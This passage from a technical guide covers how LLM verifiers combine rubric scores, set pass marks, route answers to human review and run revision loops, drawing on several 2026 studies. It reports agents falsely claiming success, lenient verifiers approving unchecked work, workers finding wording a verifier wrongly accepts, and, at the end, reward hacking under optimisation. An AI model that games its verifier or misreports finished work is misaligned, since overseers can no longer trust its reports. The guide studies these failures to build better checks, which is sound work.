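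The last edit replaces one supported figure with another, but the new figure isn't among the points the answer needed to make. If all three scores fell, the verifier would be basing them on a single overall impression. If none fell, it would be failing to register that the answer no longer gives the cost. One answer is weak evidence, so a developer would need to repeat each type of edit on a few dozen answers and have people confirm what changed.

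This test can't fully separate hallucination from groundedness, because the two overlap. Usefulness is also hard to isolate, because a reader would probably notice most of these edits. The accurate history of how the city approved the lane is a better test of usefulness, because a verifier that gives it a 4 is probably counting accuracy twice.

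## Turning five scores into a decision to accept or reject

The software that runs the worker has to combine the verifier's five scores into a single decision to accept or reject the answer. In the bus-lane case, groundedness, specificity and coverage are already shares between 0 and 1, but the other two scores need converting. Hallucination becomes freedom from fabrication, the share of claims the worker didn't make up, so that a higher number is better on every criterion. A usefulness score of 3 becomes 0.50 because it is halfway up the scale from 1 to 5.

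The table compares the worker's answer with three others: the same answer without claim 4 (the invented 8% rise in passenger numbers), the evasive reply that gave no figures, and the accurate history of how the city approved the lane.

| | Worker's answer | Without claim 4 | Evasive reply | History of the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
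| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom from fabrication | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Lowest score** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

### What each rule lets an answer trade

The simplest rule is to accept any answer whose mean score reaches a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.60, this rule accepts the worker's answer, including the invented figure. It also accepts the history, which doesn't answer the question, because three perfect scores make up for two zeros. With a mean, strength in one quality can always make up for weakness in another, and weighting the scores only changes by how much. Counting groundedness twice lowers the worker's answer to 0.58, which fails, but raises the history to 0.67.

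If a rule uses only the lowest score, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another, so the evasive reply and the history both get 0. But the rule ignores improvements on all but the lowest-scoring criteria. For example, removing the invented claim from the worker's answer leaves its score at 0.50. The rule also treats 0.50 as equally bad on every criterion, although leaving out two optional points is much less serious than inventing half the claims.

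A gate is a criterion whose failure blocks acceptance whatever the other scores are. A gate that fails any answer containing a fabrication rejects the worker's answer, but by itself it would accept the evasive reply, which invents nothing. Applying the gate and then taking the mean score works better. This rejects the worker's answer, accepts the version without claim 4 at 0.67, and rejects the evasive reply at 0.40. It still accepts the history, so the developer would need a second gate on usefulness or a slightly higher pass mark.

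Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, add a milder kind of gate called a blocker:

- If any gate fails, the score is 0.
- If a blocker fails, the score is the weighted sum of the criteria or a cap such as 0.60, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, the score is the weighted sum.

Gates cover conditions that a maintainer would never compromise on, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Blockers cap the overall score of a change that lacks an essential property, however well it scores on everything else. A developer who uses blockers to decide acceptance must set the pass mark above the cap, because a change capped at 0.60 can still pass if the mark is 0.60.

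Deducting points for a serious fault is weaker than a gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can offset a deduction by adding more. If the bus-lane worker kept its invented figure and added four supported claims, groundedness would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and freedom from fabrication from 0.75 to 0.88, but the gate would still reject the answer. *CARE* (2026) does the same in training by multiplying the total by 0 whenever an answer violates a hard constraint.

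#### The price of a gate

Each added gate also makes the verifier more likely to reject a sound answer. If an answer must pass five gates, and each independently fails 5% of sound answers, the system rejects about 23% of sound answers (1 − 0.95⁵). *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, takes the strictest approach and makes every criterion a gate. It also counts a run as not passing when the judge finds a criterion ambiguous.

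All-or-nothing rules discard a lot of partial success. On *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the best agent met 81% of the criteria on average, and leading agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed. Small variations in judging can also leave a complete submission slightly below 100, so *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which averages three judge scores, sets its threshold for full completion at 99.9.

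A gate can include some tolerance. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer gets 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so one partly met essential criterion is acceptable. For a verifier, gates make most sense on a few criteria where failure is unacceptable and its judgment is dependable.

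### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on a weighted mean depends on both its weight and the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. Suppose a verifier gives grounded answers an average of 0.9 on groundedness and ungrounded ones 0.3, but gives useful answers an average of 0.6 on usefulness and the rest 0.5. With equal weights, being grounded raises an answer's mean score six times as much as being useful.

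Rescaling the scores so that all the gaps match can make the judge's rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this with a small judge, Mistral 7B, using the correct labels to rescale the scores. In five of six comparisons, the judge then ranked fewer groups of answers entirely correctly. In one of them, the share fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happens partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

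Adjusting the weights may not help much either. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and individual verdicts fixed and changed only the weighting and grouping, which brought no consistent improvement. Improving the criteria is probably a better use of a developer's time. These experiments compared different kinds of average, so they don't show whether gates help.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes another weakness of fixed weights, which is that the judge's uncertain verdicts count as much as its confident ones.

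### Criteria that depend on one another

The specificity credit for claim 4 is an example of what Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call false credit: one criterion adds to the score although another that it relies on has failed. Their method, GEAR, first maps which criteria depend on which, then discounts the dependent ones. With one prerequisite, the formula is

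adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of the credit that survives if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. They set it to 0 for criteria that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer, which is relevant only if the answer gives medical advice.

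If specificity depends strongly on support from the evidence, claim 4 keeps 0.2 of its credit. The specificity of the worker's answer then falls from 0.75 to (1 + 1 + 0.2) ÷ 4, or 0.55, and the mean falls from 0.60 to 0.56, which no longer passes. If the verifier were only half sure that claim 4 lacked support, the claim would keep 0.6 of its credit. Setting λ to 0 removes the credit when the prerequisite fails, which Lv and colleagues call hard gating. Unlike an acceptance gate, hard gating cancels only the dependent criterion, not the whole score.

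Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and compared their average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft discount (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that it throws away deserved credit whenever the judge wrongly fails a prerequisite. In human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the deserved credit, and the soft discount kept 65%.

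These results come from training, where a model learns from small differences between scores. An acceptance decision has only two outcomes, so a strict gate on fabrication may still be right. But the results are a reason not to let one unreliable verdict override several others.

### False accepts and false rejects

To find out how often the final decisions are wrong, a developer has to compare them with known results. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for teams of three agents. A planner read the full requirements, and an executor did the work from a short brief. A verifier, which couldn't edit files or run tests, then read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, and passed or failed the result. A fixed script determined whether each result was sound.

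| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 285 | 20 |
| Unsound | 384 | 394 |

The false-accept rate is 384 ÷ 778, or 49.4%, and the false-reject rate is 20 ÷ 305, or 6.6%. How much an accepted answer can be trusted also depends on how many answers were sound before verification. If 60 out of 100 answers are sound, a verifier with these rates accepts 56 of them (93.4% of 60) and 20 of the unsound ones (49.4% of 40), so about 74% of the accepted answers are sound. In the experiment, 28% of all results were sound, compared with 43% of the accepted ones.

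The verifiers were all small, inexpensive models, and their false-accept rates ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Almost half of the 2,025 runs ended without a verdict. Counting these as rejections lowers the overall false-accept rate to 22.3%, which still means that the verifiers accepted more than one in five unsound results. The rate was 38.7% on tasks whose scripts had passed an audit. Stronger verifiers that can run tests would probably do better.

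Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a stricter verifier on simulated customer service for an online shop. The verifier used the same model as the agent and received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, with no access to the shop's database. It still rejected 83 of 137 invalid episodes, along with 16 of 92 correct ones. This raised the share of correct episodes from 40% (92 of 229) before the check to 58% (76 of 130) among those accepted. The agent had never claimed success in six of the 54 invalid episodes accepted, so the verifier let through 48 false claims of success.

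At these rates, a verifier that received 60 sound and 40 unsound answers would accept about 50 of the sound ones and 16 of the unsound ones. Sound answers would make up 76% of those accepted, barely more than with the *TeamBench* rates, but the verifier would reject 10 sound answers instead of 4. Error rates may also differ between tasks. In a small trial on airline bookings, the same kind of verifier again rejected 61% of invalid episodes, but it rejected 7 of 17 correct ones too.

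### Setting the pass mark by the cost of errors

Raising the pass mark lets through fewer unsound answers and rejects more sound ones. The best mark therefore depends on what each error costs. The table uses invented figures for 100 answers, of which 60 are sound:

| Pass mark | Unsound accepted | Sound rejected | Total cost if each error costs 1 | If a false accept costs 5 | If a false reject costs 5 |
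|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 123 | **39** |
| 0.60 | 14 | 9 | **23** | 79 | 59 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 21 | 26 | **46** | 110 |

A service that summarises news for one reader might set the acceptance threshold at 0.50, since an error does little harm and a missing summary is annoying. A city that publishes figures about its bus lane might set it at 0.70.

For a single answer, the rule is to accept when

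probability that the answer is sound > L ÷ (L + V)

where L is the cost of accepting an unsound answer and V the cost of rejecting a sound one. If L is four times V, the answer should be at least 80% likely to be sound.

To find out how likely an answer with a combined score of 0.80 is to be sound, a developer has to check a sample of answers that scored around 0.80 and count how many are sound. The proportion won't necessarily be 80%. Some models score more strictly than others, so the developer has to repeat the check whenever the model behind the verifier changes.

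The same reasoning shows whether a check is worthwhile. In the retail experiment, the verifier stopped 83 false claims of success and withheld 16 correct results, at a cost of less than a cent per episode. Ignoring that cost, the check is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about a fifth (16 ÷ 83) as much damage as withholding a correct result. Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, but theirs leaves out the damage from withholding correct results.

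When errors do little damage, helping the worker may be more useful than checking its answers. A prewritten plan for each task raised the agent's success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with shuffled text of the same length. If an action is hard to undo, the verifier has to check it before the agent takes it. The retail verifier judged each episode after it had ended, when a wrong refund or cancellation might already have gone through.

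### When to hand over to a person

A human review adds a third option with its own price. Suppose that accepting an unsound answer costs $50, rejecting a sound one costs $10, and a review costs $4 and always gives the right verdict. If p is the probability that the answer is sound, the expected costs are:

- Accept: $50 × (1 − p)
- Reject: $10 × p
- Review: $4

Accepting is cheapest when p is above 0.92, and rejecting is cheapest when p is below 0.40. Answers in between should go to a person for review. Without human review, the system would accept anything above 0.83. The middle range widens as reviews get cheaper and disappears when a review costs more than about $8.30. Answers that the verifier marks as "not verified" are good candidates for review.

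Human reviewers also make mistakes. In 17 *TeamBench* sessions, a person acted as the verifier alongside two agents. The typical session lasted three minutes, and the reviewers passed 16 of the 17 results. When Kim and colleagues later ran the script on the saved files, only four passed, although they couldn't fully recreate the test environment, so the true number may be higher. A quick approval by a person can therefore add work without much protection.

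### Choosing the best of several answers

Choosing the best of several attempts, as Kwok and colleagues' verifier did, is a different task from accepting or rejecting one answer. A verifier that scores everything a point too low will reject too many answers at a fixed pass mark, but it will still choose the same answer as the best. Conversely, a verifier that easily tells good answers from terrible ones may be unable to separate four decent answers to the same question.

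Landesberg (2026) measured this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 chatbot requests with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Some requests get good answers from every model, while others get poor answers from all of them. Agreement about these differences between requests raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between four answers to one request.

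Landesberg measured the benefit of choosing as

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) ÷ (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. One reason it didn't do better was that it used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same request tied.

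Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. This test was easier than the main one because the judge had only two answers to choose from, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than separate scores. Direct comparison is therefore a good choice for two answers, but a developer should test it before using it on more.

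Recovery also depended heavily on the choice of judge. On a shared sample of 500 requests, it ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose correlation within a request was 0.70. Calibration, which rescales the scores to match the reference, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

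Since the best of several answers may still be unacceptable, the winner also has to pass the gates and the pass mark.

Landesberg also tested ways to decide which choices to send for a more trustworthy judgment. A narrow gap between the top scores was a weak signal. Disagreement between repeated judgments, or a wide confidence interval, worked better but captured only 26% of the benefit of sending exactly the right cases.

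## Sending the verdict back to the worker and deciding when to stop

A system that rejects an answer can discard it, or it can return the answer to the worker with the verifier's reasons and ask for another attempt. The second option creates a loop:

1. The worker drafts an answer.
2. The verifier judges it against the rubric and the evidence.
3. If the answer passes, the loop ends.
4. If no rounds are left, the loop ends without an accepted answer.
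5. Otherwise, the worker receives the verifier's reasons and revises, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In the bus-lane case, the verifier might report that no source mentions passenger numbers, that source A covers only route 12 in the morning, and that the answer leaves out the overrun and the shops. The worker could then write: "Morning journeys on route 12 fell from 40 to 34 minutes, or 15%. The scheme cost $2.0 million, $0.4 million over budget. Of 50 shops, 30 say they lost customers. The sources don't give passenger numbers." Every claim now has support, and coverage rises from 2/4 to 4/4.

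A revision can also make an answer worse. The worker might replace the invented 8% with another invented figure, or drop the correct cost while rewriting a sentence. The verifier therefore has to check the whole revised answer, including claims that passed before.

Some systems change the fifth step. In Microsoft's Critique, the reviewer itself rewrites the draft, and GSAR chooses between rewriting the text and investigating again.

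### What to send back

The verifier can tell the worker more or less about what went wrong:

| What the worker receives | Bus-lane example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.60 | The worker can't tell which claim to change |
| The failed criteria | Groundedness: fail | It may delete claim 3, which is sound |
| The failing claim and the evidence | Claim 4: sources A, B and C don't mention passenger numbers | It may keep a vaguer version, such as "Passenger numbers rose" |
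| An instruction | Delete claim 4 or find a source for it | If the instruction is wrong, following it can spoil a good answer |

In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the feedback matters. Their workers edited TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. For example, a worker asked to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark might misread the code and remove the fins instead. The loop ran for up to five rounds on each of 100 tasks and ended early only when the verifier gave full marks. Eight people rated the drawings from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as perfect.

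| Feedback | Perfect drawings, Qwen3-VL-30B as worker | Perfect drawings, Gemini 3 Flash as worker |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 20–24 | About 75 |
| The same sentence every time, saying that the change is missing | 28–30 | Fewer than in the first draft |
| Gemini's explanation, with a score | 33–36 | Slightly more than in the first draft |
| A score based on similarity to known perfect drawings | 28–30 | Up to 85 |

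Qwen, the weaker worker, gained most from explanations. Gemini usually got the drawing right on the first try, so it gained most from a reliable signal to stop before it made the drawing worse. The similarity score gave Gemini about ten more perfect drawings but helped Qwen no more than the fixed sentence did. Reux and colleagues conclude that developers should test separately whether a verifier scores well and whether its feedback guides the worker.

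A real product can't use the similarity score, because it requires perfect drawings to compare with. The score also matched human ratings of Qwen's drawings less closely, with a correlation of 0.37, compared with up to 0.77 for Gemini's scores. Inaccurate scores, as well as the lack of an explanation, may therefore have hurt Qwen's results.

The researchers also read 138 revision steps to find out which feedback worked. Feedback led to a perfect drawing only when it located the fault precisely, said what to change, covered every fault and kept to the original request. In the bus lane example, "some claims lack support" doesn't locate the fault or say what to change. Feedback that mentions only claim 4 doesn't cover every fault, so the worker would leave claim 2 as it is. Even good feedback sometimes had no effect, because the worker reformatted the code or ignored the comments.

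All the language-model verifiers tended to be lenient. When Gemini judged its own drawings from both the code and the images, 29% of those it accepted were imperfect, even with the best cut-off. When Qwen judged its own, the figure was about 70%. A wrong acceptance is especially harmful in a loop because it ends the work before the worker receives feedback it could have used.

### The loop in Anthropic's Outcomes

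Anthropic's Outcomes offers the loop as a ready-made feature. The developer supplies a description of the task for the worker and a rubric for the grader. After each draft, a grader with a fresh context reads the finished file, gives a verdict on each criterion and explains any failures. The worker gets this explanation and revises. The loop runs for three rounds by default and 20 at most. An evaluation can end in five ways:

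| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session stops |
| Needs revision | At least one criterion failed | The worker starts another round |
| Maximum iterations reached | No rounds are left | The worker gets one closing turn, with no further check |
| Failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task | The session stops |
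| Interrupted | Someone stopped the work | The developer can set a new outcome |

Only a result of "satisfied" means the grader accepted the work. A session that runs out of rounds also leaves a file, so the developer's software has to check the result before passing the file on.

Nowicki and Bhat published a complete run in which the worker wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the US. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each. For example, the task only mentioned "demand charges", the fees a station pays for its peak power use, but the rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. The grader, which used the same model and tools as the worker, also opened every cited web page, searched it for the quoted words and judged whether they supported the claim.

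| Version | Topics passed | What the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5 of 7 | No figure for demand charges; a news article as the source for a company's loss |
| First revision | 6 of 7 | A press release as the source for the loss |
| Second revision | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

The worker found the net loss of EVgo, an electric vehicle charging company, in a press release that EVgo had filed on the US financial regulator's website. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report, so the verifier rejected the answer a second time. Without that requirement, the loop would have ended a round earlier with a weaker source. The whole run took 13 minutes.

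All six citations passed the grader's checks in every round, so the loop did little to improve groundedness. It made the brief more specific and improved one of its sources.

The final 7 out of 7 was probably too high. The rubric required EVgo's most recent report, and the worker cited a loss for 2024. By the time of the run, in May 2026, the company had almost certainly filed later reports. The grader enforced the type of document but seems not to have checked its date.

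Nowicki and Bhat warn that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything." If the rubric says only to check that the brief covers demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and approve it without opening a source. They recommend the following:

- Require proof for each pass, such as a figure or an opened page.
- Rule out likely shortcuts, such as replacing a dead link with a copy from another website.
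- Fix the format of the feedback, with one line for each failure and what to do about it.
- List what the grader should ignore, so that the loop doesn't continue over matters of style.

If several runs reach the round limit with the same problem unfixed, the worker probably can't act on the feedback, and more rounds will only add to the cost.

They also prefer a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because a needless rejection only adds another round. That assumes the worker won't damage a good answer while revising it, but workers often do.

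In Anthropic's own tests, Outcomes raised the share of tasks completed successfully by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success in producing files rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the cost of the extra rounds, and "up to 10 points" is the best case, so a developer can't infer a typical gain from it.

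### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

A loop can also run without a separate verifier. In Self-Refine (2023), a model comments on its own output and then revises it. Other work soon found that models without a reliable outside signal could fail to recognise their own errors and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, as Wu, Shen and colleagues recount in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026). In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues still found no consensus on when self-correction works.

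Two systems from 2026 give the verifier more help. The first, DeepVerifier, checks the answers of research agents. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, designed it around the idea that checking one doubtful fact is easier than solving the whole task again:

1. An agent summarises the worker's transcript, recording each source and what the worker took from it. The transcripts they studied averaged 8.2 million tokens, far too long for a model to read at once.
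2. The agent compares the summary with a list of 13 types of failure, which the researchers derived from 555 errors in earlier runs, and picks out suspicious steps.
3. It writes up to three questions that would settle the doubts, such as whether a source really gives a certain figure.
4. A second agent searches for the answers.
5. A judge scores the worker's answer from 1 to 4. Anything below 3 goes back with instructions for another attempt.

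They compared DeepVerifier with two simpler versions on tasks that require web browsing. The published percentages imply 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't search for answers to its questions | 36 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Searches, but checks the task as a whole | 22 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| DeepVerifier | 12 of 42 | 10 of 48 |

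DeepVerifier catches far more errors, but it also sends back about a fifth of the right answers, which limits the benefit of additional rounds. Wan and colleagues tested the loop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on the 165 development questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.1% after four rounds, then fell to 58.9% after ten. They explain that the loop corrected many wrong answers at first but soon corrected far fewer. It turned right answers into wrong ones more slowly, but kept doing so in later rounds.

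Results can also vary a lot from one round to the next. On XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, fell back to 41% after the third and ended at 44%. A developer who tested only a three-round loop would have seen no improvement from the verifier.

Some of the gain may come from extra research rather than the verdicts. If DeepVerifier's searches turned up the correct answer, the judge could pass it on to the worker.

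The second system, *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), checks mathematical solutions with two agents. One follows the solution from the problem to the result, and the other works backwards from the result to see whether it satisfies the problem. Both can run Python code. *AgentV-RL* trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play both roles, rewarding it when its verdict matches the known answer.

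They also measured how many answers each round corrected and spoiled. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, 80.6% of the first answers were right. The table gives the changes in percentage points of all problems:

| Verifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL | +14.5, −0.5 | +0.4, −0.9 | +1.0, −1.0 | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | +11.1, −0.9 | +2.4, −1.1 | +1.2, −1.4 | 92.0% |
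| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6, −1.1 | +3.3, −4.6 | +3.3, −3.3 | 82.8% |

In the first round, AgentV-RL's feedback led the worker to correct about three-quarters of its wrong answers. The next two rounds did not raise accuracy further, and it ended half a point below its peak. With Llama as verifier, the second round undid part of the first round's gain. AgentV-RL's second round did more harm on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the worker changed two right answers to wrong ones and corrected none.

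These results are compatible with the earlier doubts about self-correction, since both verifiers had outside help. DeepVerifier could search, and AgentV-RL could run code and had learned from problems with known answers. But even Llama's comments produced a net gain in the first round, so feedback without such help can sometimes be useful. The results are weaker evidence about research reports, where a revision can correct one claim and make another worse.

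### How false accepts build up over several rounds

A verifier that makes few errors in one round can make many in a loop. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unsound answer 20% of the time, the worker never manages to repair the answer, and each check is independent. The chance that the verifier has accepted the answer after five rounds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

After 20 rounds, the maximum in Outcomes, it is 99%. With DeepVerifier's rate of 29%, it reaches 81% after five.

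Real checks aren't fully independent. If the worker resubmits the same text and the verifier runs at temperature 0, the verdict will probably stay the same, so extra rounds add little risk of a false accept. But the worker usually changes the text, and each new version is another chance to find wording that the verifier wrongly accepts. The worker may also learn from the feedback what the verifier tends to accept, which makes a false accept more likely in later rounds.

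Successful repairs reduce the risk of accepting an unsound answer. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of unsound answers at each check, the worker repairs half of those sent back, and repaired answers always pass. With no limit on rounds, the share of initially unsound answers eventually accepted without being repaired is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If the worker repairs only one in ten, the share is 71%. A developer can therefore reduce false accepts by improving the feedback, even if the verifier's error rate stays the same.

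A fixed limit on rounds is the simplest protection and needs no labelled data, but it is the same for every answer. Three recent papers describe methods that use data from earlier runs to decide when to stop, and each method controls a different risk.

### Stopping when a revision would do more harm than good

Wu and colleagues compare what another revision could repair with what it could spoil. Their rule needs three numbers:

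- b, the probability that the current answer is right
- α, the probability that a revision makes a wrong answer right
- β, the probability that a revision makes a right answer wrong

The expected gain from one more revision is

gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β

Another revision is worthwhile as long as b, the probability that the current answer is right, is below α ÷ (α + β), where α is the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs and β is the share of right answers that it spoils. The loop should stop once b reaches that point. For example, if revisions repair half of the wrong answers and spoil a tenth of the right ones, the worker should continue until the answer is 83% likely to be right.

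The verifier's error rates affect the decision through b. Suppose that 60% of first drafts are right, and that the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. After one acceptance, b is 0.87, which is above 0.83, so the loop stops. After one rejection, b is

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16

and the worker should revise. But for a worker that repairs only a tenth of the wrong answers and spoils 60% of the right ones, the stopping point is 0.14. Even a rejected answer is then better left alone, although it is probably wrong. Wu and colleagues' rule would return it as it stands, whereas a product could discard it or give it to a person.

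To estimate b, the method collects eight verdicts from the verifier on each version of the answer. It estimates the verifier's error rates from repeated verdicts, without labels, and estimates α and β from up to 300 pairs of answers, labelled before and after revision. It assumes that these rates stay the same from round to round and that the eight verdicts are independent once we know whether the answer is right. The rates could change if the worker becomes less able to repair the answers that remain, and the verdicts are not independent if the verifier repeats the same mistake. The stopping rule also looks only one revision ahead.

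In most of their experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the worker an unsuitable prompt for revisions, to find out what happens when revising does harm. The table gives the share of final answers that were right on GSM8K:

| Model and prompt | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, suitable prompt | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
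| Qwen2.5 3B, unsuitable prompt | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, unsuitable prompt | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, the stopping rule beats five forced revisions by 60.6 points, but almost all of that gap comes from avoiding the damage those revisions do. It beats making no revision by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. In the first row, where revisions helped, the rule stopped too early and lost three points. Few products would force five revisions regardless of the verdicts, so a more useful comparison is with a loop that stops when most of the eight verdicts are favourable. With the unsuitable prompt, that loop reached 69.0%, against 72.2% for the rule.

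The rule fails in the third row because Llama accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Its repeated verdicts contained too little information to estimate its error rates, and adding examples didn't help. For such cases, Wu and colleagues offer the keep-best rule, which replaces the earlier answer only if the new one gets at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight. The keep-best rule recovered nearly all the loss. It gives up some of the gain when revisions work well, but it is a safer default for a developer who doesn't yet know how often the worker spoils good answers.

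Even a good verifier needs a stopping rule. With a much more discerning verifier, five forced revisions still reduced the share of right answers on GSM8K from 72.7% to 9.7%, because the worker changed right answers to wrong ones. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer workers may make this mistake less often.

### Limiting how often the loop accepts a wrong answer

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a rule that lets a developer limit false accepts, for example to 10%. It assumes a lightweight verifier that runs in every round and a trustworthy but resource-intensive check, such as expert review, that is available only for past runs. The limit applies to the expected share of accepted answers that the trustworthy check would reject. If the loop returns a single answer, this is the probability that a run ends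 by accepting a wrong one.

In each round, the rule asks whether the verifier's recent scores look more like those of a right answer than a wrong one would usually produce. It calculates

E = (n + 1) × w ÷ (w + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where w measures how typical the new answer's scores are of right answers, and w₁ to wₙ measure the same for n wrong answers from the same round of past runs. If the new answer is also wrong, E averages at most 1, so a large value is evidence that the answer is right.

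Each round is another chance to make a mistake, so the rounds have to share the permitted risk. If a 10% limit is divided equally over five rounds, the first accepted answer needs an E of at least 50 (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2)). E cannot exceed n + 1, so the basic rule needs at least 49 wrong answers from the same round before it can accept anything. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to relax this threshold while staying within the risk limit.

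The guarantee allows the worker to adapt to the verifier's feedback in any way during a run. But it requires the past runs to have used the same worker and verifier as the new run, on the same kind of tasks. After a model update, the developer would need new labelled runs to restore the guarantee.

The limit is a share of all runs, including those in which the loop accepts no answer. If only half of all runs end in an accepted answer, up to 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong without exceeding a 10% limit. A developer who promises users a certain accuracy should therefore also measure errors among accepted answers.

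The method was tested on simulated data and on protein design, where one structure-prediction program served as the low-compute verifier and AlphaFold 3 as the high-compute check. Written answers would be harder to label because experts often disagree about whether an answer is sound.

### Stopping a failing run early

A loop can also waste time on an attempt that will never succeed. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, monitor the verifier's scores after every step of the worker's run and stop it when failure looks likely enough. After each step, they estimate

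M = probability of these scores in a failing run ÷ probability of these scores in a successful run

and stop the run if M exceeds a threshold.

Frequent checks create the same problem as repeated rounds. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good runs and the checks are independent, ten checks stop 40% of them. To avoid this, the method finds the highest value that M reached in each successful past run, then sets the threshold so that only a small share of those runs cross it. The method needs at least 29 successful past runs to give 95% confidence that it stops no more than 10% of good runs. The experiments used a few hundred labelled runs, because M also had to be estimated. Like the previous method, this one assumes that new runs resemble the old ones.

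Across six datasets and three agents, E-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than simpler thresholds on the verifier's scores. In one case, it kept 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Cancelling a fifth of the runs at random would save about as many tokens but keep only roughly 80% of the accuracy, so the scores were informative. Saving those tokens still reduced accuracy noticeably.

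In its standard form, the method limits how many good runs it stops. For a verifier that decides whether to accept an answer, it is usually more important to limit how many bad answers get through. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can do this by swapping the roles of successful and failing runs. The threshold then depends on labelled failures, and if the verifier's scores separate the two groups poorly, the system may reject many good runs to stay within the limit.

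## What happens when the worker is optimised against the verifier

A revision loop can accept unsound answers by chance. Optimisation also changes the worker in whatever direction raises its score, so if some bad answers score well, the worker will produce more of them. This is called reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls.

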